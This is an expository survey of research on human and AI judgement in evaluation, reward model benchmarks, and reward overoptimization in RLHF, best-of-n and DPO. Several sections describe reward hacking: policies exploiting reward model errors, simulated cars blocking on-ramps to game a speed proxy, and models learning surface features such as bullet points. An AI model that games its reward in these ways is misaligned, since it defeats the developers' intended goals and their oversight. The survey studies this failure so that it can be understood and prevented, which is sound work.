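In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had crowdworkers check 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. Judged against labels from high-quality raters, individual verdicts were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and the majority verdict of five or six raters was right 80.6 per cent of the time. In a later round with the same pool of raters, individuals reached 82.7 per cent without AI help. Jain and colleagues credit practice, but extra time and selection could also explain part of the gain, because the raters had slowed from 25.2 sentences an hour to 13.0 (an average that includes groups with AI help) and weaker raters may have left the pool.

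The same team tested people without help and with nine different kinds of help. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. It was right 87.7 per cent of the time overall, but only 60.5 per cent of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. On those sentences, people were right 69.3 per cent of the time without help and 73.3 per cent when shown only the search results and quotations. Showing the reasoning and verdict as well made no significant difference overall, because it raised accuracy when the verdict was right and reduced it when the verdict was wrong. With quotations alone, people's accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the AI's verdict was right and did not fall where it was wrong.

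The best system in the study used the AI's verdict for sentences where the AI was confident, and a majority vote of raters who had seen the quotations for the rest. It was right 91.3 per cent of the time. In the later round, however, quotations no longer measurably helped the more practised raters, and showing them the AI's full output, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. A developer who measures an assistant's value only once may therefore be wrong about it a few months later.

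People can also hurry without a deadline. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one step after another by an AI agent stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Replacing ordinary raters with an expert seems to change few of the verdicts on which ordinary raters agree. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 items from a dataset of hate speech on TikTok without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert matched 96.3 per cent of the crowd's unanimous verdicts but only 71.8 per cent of its majority verdicts on items that had divided the raters. The expert was not necessarily right about the divisive items, since a second expert might well have disagreed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* gave several experts the same 20 texts. The experts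 agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time on the ten texts where language models agreed most, and 60 per cent of the time on the ten where models agreed least. Agreement among non-experts fell in much the same way.

### Second thoughts

Slower review can also overturn labels that quick raters agree on. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators sorted Arabic posts related to anxiety into categories. One author then checked all 1,000 posts against the written guidelines, and a second author checked every proposed label. Both annotators had put 189 posts in the leftover category, and only 93 of them stayed there. More than half of the rest moved because of a single rule about news reports, which suggests that both annotators had overlooked or misread it. The final labels also have a weakness, because the same two people reviewed everything and may have influenced each other.

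Discussion can produce real agreement as well as wear down the person in the minority. The evaluators for *FactPICO* (2024) checked plain-language summaries of medical studies and at first often disagreed. Clearer instructions solved part of the problem. The evaluators then talked through their largest disagreements, and agreement rose even on 15 new documents that they labelled independently afterwards, evidently because they had come to read the criteria in the same way. It helped that they could check each summary against its source.

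Opinions about policy have no such source. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) recorded people's positions on a seven-point scale at the start, after they had reflected alone, and after a group discussion, to separate the effect of thinking from the effect of talking. One participant supported work requirements for Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. After an AI asked questions about how the rule would operate, the participant recognized that their support rested on "abstract arguments".

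People sometimes change their minds because they learn how things turned out, which deliberation beforehand could not have told them. In *RLHS* (2025), 200 people rated AI assistants in shopping scenarios, both immediately and in hindsight. A model trained on immediate feedback at first scored slightly higher than one trained on simulated hindsight, but satisfaction with it then fell sharply, and it scored lower in the later ratings. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, looked for the same effect in everyday use. Over two weeks, eight people rated their conversations with chatbots and reconsidered 71 of them after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Most changes in trust were downward (p = 0.045), but this is weak evidence given that the study had eight participants and six rated qualities.

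Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gives a reason to doubt that the verdict reached after deliberation is the true one and the quick verdict a distorted version of it. Raters compared pairs of texts, and experimenters secretly swapped some of their stated preferences. The raters failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps. This fits the suspicion of Ghafouri and colleagues that quick ratings range from genuine preferences to answers that reflect no preference at all. If a rater had no real preference to begin with, deliberation creates a verdict rather than uncovering one, and that verdict may depend on who led the discussion.

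### When experts still disagree

The gap between quick and careful judgement is well defined only if careful judges roughly agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they do when judging which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a question with no established correct answer. Ten researchers in the field scored 135 model-written proposals, with four researchers scoring each. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

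To see whether discussion led to a common answer, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's verdicts with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. They agreed 53 per cent of the time before discussion and 49 per cent afterwards, about what guessing would give (50 per cent). The paper's headline figure, a rise from 53 to 68 per cent, compares all the verdicts before discussion with only the most confident ones after it. Among confident verdicts alone, agreement rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but there were only 76 comparisons before and 65 after, so chance could account for the difference.

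The researchers recorded the discussions and used language models to sort the disagreements by cause. In 17 per cent of cases one person had misread the proposal, in 6 per cent both found it confusing, and in 9 per cent one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time and care could remove these disagreements, which make up about a third of the total. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalize, and 21 per cent from different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. An experiment might settle some of the disagreements about expectations, but those about what should count may not involve a mistake.

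Full deliberation might still do better. The schedule allowed about six minutes to consider each proposal alone and four to discuss it, and one reader of *TASTE* objected that this is too little time to form a considered opinion.

Some arithmetic shows what such disagreement does to a measurement. Suppose that every question has a right answer, that each careful verdict is correct with probability q, and that careful judges make their mistakes independently. Two of them then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 68 per cent agreement implies that q is 0.8. A proxy that is correct with probability p will agree with one of these judges at the rate:

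pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + (2q − 1)(p − ½)

With q at 0.8, every difference between proxies shrinks to 60 per cent of its true size. Raters who are right 90 per cent of the time would score 74 per cent, and raters who are right 70 per cent of the time would score 62 per cent. If the judges agree only half the time, q is 0.5 and every proxy scores 50 per cent, however accurate it is. If the judges disagree because they value different things, there is no p to estimate.

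Baig and colleagues kept only 92 pairs on which a confident researcher had given clearly different scores. They estimate that other researchers agree with those labels 77 per cent of the time. This selection gives a usable reference standard but leaves out most of the questions that divide experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) kept the disagreements instead. Three experts each made 1,050 judgements of conversations, and the paper takes their reasonable differences as evidence that nobody should treat expert labels as the truth.

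Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that the most important judgements about AI safety are "fuzzy" and "hard to supervise". A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, so that reasonable experts may disagree, and hard to supervise if human judgement of it is also systematically flawed. Their examples include deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a more advanced one. They think structured deliberation would help, but probably not enough. Oversight schemes that split a hard question into easier ones usually assume that a person can judge each part correctly, but some of the parts will be fuzzy too.

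Agreement after full deliberation would not guarantee a correct answer either. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. Even with unlimited time, a panel of the best of them would probably have endorsed it. Experiments and a better theory corrected the mistake.

Seeing the outcomes of a decision can quickly settle which option was better. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), reviewers considered decisions between two directions in long tasks, then saw summaries of what each had led to. Of the 172 clear judgements they made after seeing the summaries, 170 agreed with the benchmark's label. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers cannot safely learn this way whether a powerful AI is misaligned, because releasing it to find out could be catastrophic.

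Two substitutes have been suggested for experiments on oversight. One uses questions that specialists can judge reliably but other people cannot, and measures how much a procedure helps the non-specialists. The other uses finished research projects whose results the AI has not seen. Both provide known answers to check against, but only for settled questions.

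## Reward models and why agreement with labels is a weak guide

The next step in the chain replaces human judgements with a reward model's scores. Developers usually report a reward model's quality as its agreement with labels, but this agreement can be high even when the model is a bad target for optimization.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

The usual data are pairs. For each prompt, a judge sees two responses and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability is called the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which means making the average logistic loss small:

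loss = log(1 + e^(score of rejected − score of chosen))

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they score the same, and 1.31 if the rejected response scores one point higher. Training adjusts the model most on pairs it ranks wrongly. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

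Developers then test the model on pairs they kept out of training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Public benchmarks are similar. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random scores would be right 25 per cent of the time. The best model in the paper's comparison, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, averaged 84.1 per cent.

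Accuracy does not measure the size of the differences between scores, so a correct order counts the same whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 10. It is also an average over the responses in the test set, which may be unlike the ones the reward model will later score.

### A small error in the worst place

Suppose a reward model ranks 99 per cent of a policy's responses perfectly but gives the top score to the other 1 per cent, which are worthless. About 2 per cent of random pairs contain exactly one worthless response, so the model's accuracy on random pairs is about 98 per cent. But best-of-100 returns a worthless response whenever it draws at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The probability is just under 10 per cent for best-of-10 and over 99 per cent for best-of-500.

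Training on the scores has the same result. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the policy with the highest average score gives only worthless responses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), explains that real reward models are vulnerable to this because strong optimization moves a policy towards kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

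A short inequality shows how far the error can grow. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error over the old policy's responses. For each of the new policy's responses, work out how many times more probable it has become, and call the average of these ratios C. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

average error under the new policy ≤ √(C · ε²)

If true values and scores in the example run from 0 to 1, the error is 1 on 1 per cent of responses and 0 on the rest, so ε² is 0.01. A policy that gives only worthless responses makes each of them 100 times more probable, so C is 100 and the limit is √(100 × 0.01) = 1, which equals the new policy's actual error. A low error on the old responses therefore guarantees little when C is large.

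Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a theorem about regret. They assume that rewards are bounded and that the reward model's mean squared error over the base policy's responses is ε², but they assume nothing about where the errors fall. They then compare best-of-N with a good policy whose C, relative to the base policy, is known. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most:

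C / N + √(N · ε²)

The first term, the risk that N draws contain no good response, shrinks as N grows. The second, the damage from errors in the scores, increases with N. Huang and colleagues also prove that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case, since best-of-N has a regret of roughly √(N · ε²) on some problems with a small C. Low average error therefore cannot rule out high regret, but the theorem does not show that a typical reward model has its errors in the worst possible place.

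### What regularization repairs

Choosing N well limits the damage, but best-of-N can still do worse than the best possible method. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen N, its worst-case regret is on the order of ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves about √(C · ε²). If ε is 0.01 and C is close to 1, these are about 0.05 and 0.01.

Their own method reaches the lower figure, up to a constant. It sets a threshold and accepts a response with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold, whereas best-of-N always returns the response with the highest score. This approximates training with a penalty on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which grows in step with C. In tests on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while that of the new method did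 not fall. But the ideal strength of the penalty depends on C and ε, which developers may not know, and no penalty can remove the regret of √(C · ε²).

RLHF normally uses a KL penalty instead. In a simplified version of the example, ordinary responses all score 0 and the worthless 1 per cent score 1. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. The share of worthless responses rises from 1 to 7 per cent with β at 0.5, to 60 per cent at 0.2, and to over 99 per cent at 0.1. A strong penalty prevents most of the damage, but it also limits real improvements, because the formula treats two responses with the same score and original probability alike.

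*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose the original model gives a certain response once in a trillion times, and the reward model scores it a million points too high. If a new policy gives this response once in a million times and is otherwise the same, its average score rises by one point. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.00001, and the average true value of its responses has hardly changed.

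Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, loosening the penalty raises true value without limit, provided true value is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit. The two open reward models they examined gave scores that looked mostly light-tailed. However, they think independence probably fails in practice. It also fails in the 1 per cent example, where the reward model overrates only worthless responses.

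Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward over the original policy's behaviour. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, they prove that:

true gain ≥ (1 / r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · (C − 1)))

If r is 0.9 and C is 5, the proxy must rise by 0.87 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any gain in the true reward. If C is 100, it must rise by 4.3. In one test, on a simulated road network, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as cars behaved like human drivers. Cars trained on it blocked the on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved faster while everyone else waited.

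They also trained a language model, with a larger reward model supplying the gold reward. The original policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty gave 16.94. In this case, using a penalty mattered far more than the choice between the two.

### Benchmark scores and the results of using a reward model

Malik and colleagues tested how well benchmark scores predict results in practice. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt, on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result on these tasks was 0.87. This may be a favourable case, because they deliberately drew the responses from a fairly weak model. Stronger models gave so many correct answers that choosing among them was a weaker test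 of the reward model.

The relationship was much weaker when they trained policies by reinforcement learning with 17 of the reward models. The policy in every run began as a version of Tulu 3, an open language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Four of the reward models show the pattern:

| Model the reward model was built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after reinforcement learning |
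|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

(The last two columns cover different sets of tasks.)

Among reward models that came from the same family as the policy and had trained on similar prompts, an 18-point gap in benchmark score made almost no difference to the trained policy. Very low scores were still informative, since the reward model that scored 6.1 reduced the policy's average to 38.0. But the reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17, which also gave the best best-of-16 result, came from a different line of models and barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues found a similar pattern on three other benchmarks. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their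 own policy's family, instead of downloading the model itself.

These figures may overstate how good the reward models are, because they come from the best checkpoint of each run and would not show a later collapse. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed such a collapse in *R-Align*. They compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing between responses. Their accuracies differed by no more than 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. But when the researchers used each model to train a copy of the same policy, one policy kept improving on mathematics, coding and general tasks while the other deteriorated sharply, even though the reward rose steadily in both runs.

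The study traced the difference to the reward models' reasons for their choices. For example, a reward model may correctly choose a comforting reply over a cold one, but only because the comforting one uses bullet points. A policy trained on such choices may learn to write bullet points instead of comforting people. On one benchmark, the reward model that ruined its policy gave reasons that missed the main point in 59 per cent of its correct choices, compared with 40 per cent for the other. Across the reward models in the study, accuracy correlated only weakly with the performance of the trained policies (0.22 to 0.38). Counting a choice as correct only if the reasons were also right raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96.

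The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. The study compared only a few reward models, and their accuracies were so close that a high correlation would have been hard to find. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also wrote most of the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them. Still, the finding that two runs with nearly equal accuracy had opposite outcomes does not depend on any correlation.

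Other studies also find that how well reward model scores predict training results depends on the benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench and the results of training policies with those models. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and found that scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in results, while scores on a benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60 per cent. A benchmark may therefore predict results well when it tests the ability that developers want the policy to have.

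Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a benchmark for individual users' preferences in *Personalized RewardBench*. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between accuracy on the benchmark and policy results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With so few models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so these results do not support their claim that accuracy is a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. Their confidence intervals cover uncertainty about each model's accuracy, which they measured on roughly a thousand pairs in each subject area, but testing more pairs does not make up for the small number of models. Older benchmarks of personal preference did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

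### When the scores barely differ

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one for it. Reinforcement learning also uses the distances between scores, because it adjusts each response's probability according to how far its score is from the average. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why a more accurate reward model can give worse results in reinforcement learning.

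Suppose a policy gives three responses equally often, and two reward models score them as follows:

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Reward model A | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Reward model B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A ranks every pair correctly, while B swaps the second and third responses. But A's scores are so close together that training on them hardly changes the policy. In a simple policy with one adjustable number for each response, the average true value at first rises 35 times as fast under B. With enough training and no penalty, however, B leads the policy to give only the second response, whose true value of 0.5 is no better than the original average, while A would eventually lead it to the third.

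Razin and colleagues measure the spread with reward variance, the variance of the scores across the responses the policy is likely to give. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. This can happen when the inaccurate model gives one good response a far higher score than all the others. The proofs assume exact gradients and extremely small training steps, and the comparison between accurate and inaccurate models also assumes a simple policy like the one above.

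Their experiments tested the idea on ordinary language models. They used a strong reward model's scores as the gold reward and trained five smaller reward models on its preferences. They made a sixth by squeezing the gold scores closer together without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had low variance. All the reward models used a common scale, so the differences were not just due to units. Training on the squeezed scores raised the gold reward more slowly than training on the less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

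After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the rise in gold reward was 0.83. The correlation for accuracy on the policy's own responses was −0.28, and the average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from six reward models, and Razin and colleagues built one of them to be accurate but to make training slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not hold in general. The figures also cover only early training. When training on a proxy continued long enough, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. With more accurate reward models, the policy typically moved less from its starting point to reach a given gold reward.

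The experiment also shows that accuracy depends heavily on which models wrote the test responses. The reward model trained entirely on other models' responses was right on 76 per cent of pairs from those models but only 59 per cent of pairs from the policy it was meant to train. The reward model trained entirely on the policy's own responses was right on 63 per cent of pairs from the other models and 66 per cent of pairs from the policy. A benchmark built from other models' responses would have ranked the two reward models in the wrong order.

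Variance also depends on the policy, since a reward model may clearly separate one policy's responses but give another's nearly identical scores. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between policies. High variance was not enough either. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for the gold reward to rise as much.

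## How the gap grows as the proxy is optimized

Benchmark scores describe a reward model before anyone has optimized a policy against it. During optimization, the proxy score normally keeps rising, while the true reward may rise for a time and then fall. Overoptimization is the stage at which the true reward falls as the proxy score rises. Finding where it begins requires a trusted measure of quality at many points during optimization, and human judgements are too expensive to collect that often.

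### A gold model and its imitators

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a gold model, the reward model from InstructGPT, which has 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers recorded the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

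They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked both scores. They shifted every scale so that the initial policy's average reward was zero, and measured the gold reward in standard deviations.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on a single prompt are erratic, but averages over many prompts change smoothly. The average gold score rises, peaks and then declines, while the average proxy score keeps rising.

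### The KL cost of best-of-n

To describe how hard they had optimized, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the initial one. For best-of-n they took it from a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

The formula follows from ranking all possible responses by proxy score and giving each a percentile, u, between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n, so its density at u is n · u^(n−1). This density is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies a response's original probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n draws, the average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

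The KL divergence is therefore 0.64 nats for best-of-4, 3.6 for best-of-100, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10.0 for best-of-60,000. Once n is large, multiplying it by ten adds only about 2.3 nats.

Researchers treated this formula as exact for years. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. However large n is, best-of-n can at most return the better response every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000. The formula is nearly exact when n draws are unlikely to contain a repeat, which is usual for long answers but not for a "yes" or "no".

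*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives similar limits for other measures of distance. Swapping the two policies in the definition of KL divergence changes the limit for best-of-n to n − 1 − log n. For best-of-1,000, the limit is then about 992 instead of 5.9, so the apparent distance depends heavily on the choice of measure.

### Two curves and their peaks

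Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that two simple formulas fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and each proxy. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The gold reward rises faster at first when α is larger and turns downwards sooner when β is larger.

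The best-of-n formula expands to αd − βd², which has slope α − 2βd. The gold reward peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α / (2β), and its value there is α² / (4β).

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4. By the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, this corresponds to n of about 147. The curve is symmetrical around its peak, so the gold reward is 0.75 at both d = 1 and d = 3, or roughly best-of-6 and best-of-22,000. A developer who used the larger n would use several thousand times as much computation for the same quality, and would see a much higher proxy score. At d = 4, or about best-of-24-million, the gold reward would fall back to zero.

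For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning formula must be wrong very close to d = 0, because its slope becomes infinite there. They chose both formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted best, not by deriving them from theory. However, they chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is a harder test than fitting existing data.

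### What changes the curve

Larger proxies were harder to overoptimize. As parameter count grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, and for reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted proxies of every size. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons brought a clear improvement, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

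The gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for the smaller one, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher level. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not increase the gold reward reached at a given divergence and had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

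Gao and colleagues suggest that two kinds of error explain the curves. If a proxy's score were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimization would select partly for noise. If that noise varied as much as the gold reward, the gold reward would rise only half as much as the proxy score. Noise of this kind can therefore slow the rise of the gold reward but cannot make it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, such as answers much longer than any in that data.

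On this account, developers could narrow the gap by collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the proxy as the policy moves. If they divide a total distance d into k equal rounds with a new proxy for each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gold reward of β · d · log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. They also caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

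### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

Although Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, they found no clean rule for its effect on α and β. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one for the highest gain a policy can reach. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning the largest divergence that the developers allow, the attainable gain grows roughly as:

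√(min(log M, K))

They derive this from a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible responses, and the gold reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any given response suits a prompt with probability p. The initial policy chooses without any information about rewards, so its average reward is μ. An informed policy has seen the results of M comparisons. Its gain, Δ, is its average reward minus μ, and the theorem states that:

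Δ ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Half of the proof ignores the comparisons and uses only the KL budget. It starts from a general inequality about the average of any quantity f under a new distribution P and an old distribution Q:

average of f under P ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log(average of e^f under Q)

Let f be t · (reward − μ), where t is a positive number still to be chosen. Then the left side is t · Δ, and the KL term is at most K. Under the initial policy the chosen reward is normally distributed, and for a normal distribution the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing everything by t gives:

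Δ ≤ K / t + tσ² / 2

The sum K / t + tσ² / 2 is smallest at t = √(2K) / σ, where the two terms are equal, which gives Δ ≤ σ · √(2K). No policy within the budget can gain more than this, even one chosen with exact knowledge of every reward.

The other half allows an unlimited KL budget and uses only the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about the rest, so choosing one of the rest yields μ on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of Z, where Z is the amount by which the best suitable response among those compared exceeds μ, or zero if none does.

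On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. The quantity e^(tZ) is no larger than 1 plus the sum of e^(t · (reward − μ)) over these responses, because the best response is itself one of the terms. The average of each term is e^(t²σ²/2), so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2). Because the exponential function curves upwards, e raised to the average of tZ is no larger than the average of e^(tZ), a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives:

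Δ ≤ log(1 + 2pM) / t + tσ² / 2

This has the same form as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the best choice of t gives Δ ≤ σ · √(2 · log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits always hold, so Δ can't exceed the smaller one.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-designed dataset can come within a constant factor of this ceiling. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking. Noisy labels don't change the ceiling, and a policy can still come within a constant factor of it, though the factor depends on the noise.

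The theorem implies that the KL budget should be about log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one cannot raise the ceiling. With an imperfect reward model, a larger budget may even lower the result, though the theorem does not predict this because it concerns the best possible use of the data.

Where data is the limit, the ceiling rises very slowly. Leaving out constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the ceiling by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent. Another 41 per cent would take a trillion comparisons. To benefit from the million comparisons, the developer would also have to double the KL budget, which for best-of-n means raising n from about 2,700 to 2.7 million. If the developer stays at best-of-1,000, where the KL divergence is 5.9, the extra comparisons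 do not raise the ceiling at all.

To test the rule, the researchers used a Llama gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained Qwen proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, varying M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward. When the labels were free of noise, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation (R²). For the smallest proxy, it accounted for 99.2 per cent, compared with 80.3 per cent for a curve based on √M and 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. The fit was almost as good when they replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled responses that imitates KL-penalized training.

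The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost equally well (99.0 per cent). When the researchers added realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, R² fell to between 95 and 96 per cent, and log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. Each curve had only ten points and two adjustable constants. One constant is an intercept, so the gain in a real set-up need not rise by exactly 41 per cent. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts.

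The proof may also fail to explain why the rule fits. In the simplified model, comparisons give no information about responses that nobody compared. Every response in the test was new, so the proof, taken literally, implies no improvement on the test. Real reward models do better because responses share features, and what a model learns about clear explanations of one topic helps it score explanations of another. The simplified model represents this only crudely, through p. The rule therefore describes well how these reward models improved with data, but its theoretical basis is less secure. The experiments used neither human labels nor reinforcement learning.

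### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves and needs no separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each original probability by e^(score/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty. Turned round, this means that a policy's own probabilities imply a score for every response:

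implied score = β · log(new probability / original probability)

DPO puts these implied scores into the logistic loss used to train reward models and adjusts the policy until the loss is small. DPO has no proxy score to push up, so one might hope that overoptimization would disappear.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization also occurs when a policy is trained directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. GPT-4 then judged how often the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset. As the policies moved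 further from the original model, this win rate rose and then fell. Policies with a weak penalty often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore confirm that a peak exists but don't show which formula describes it.

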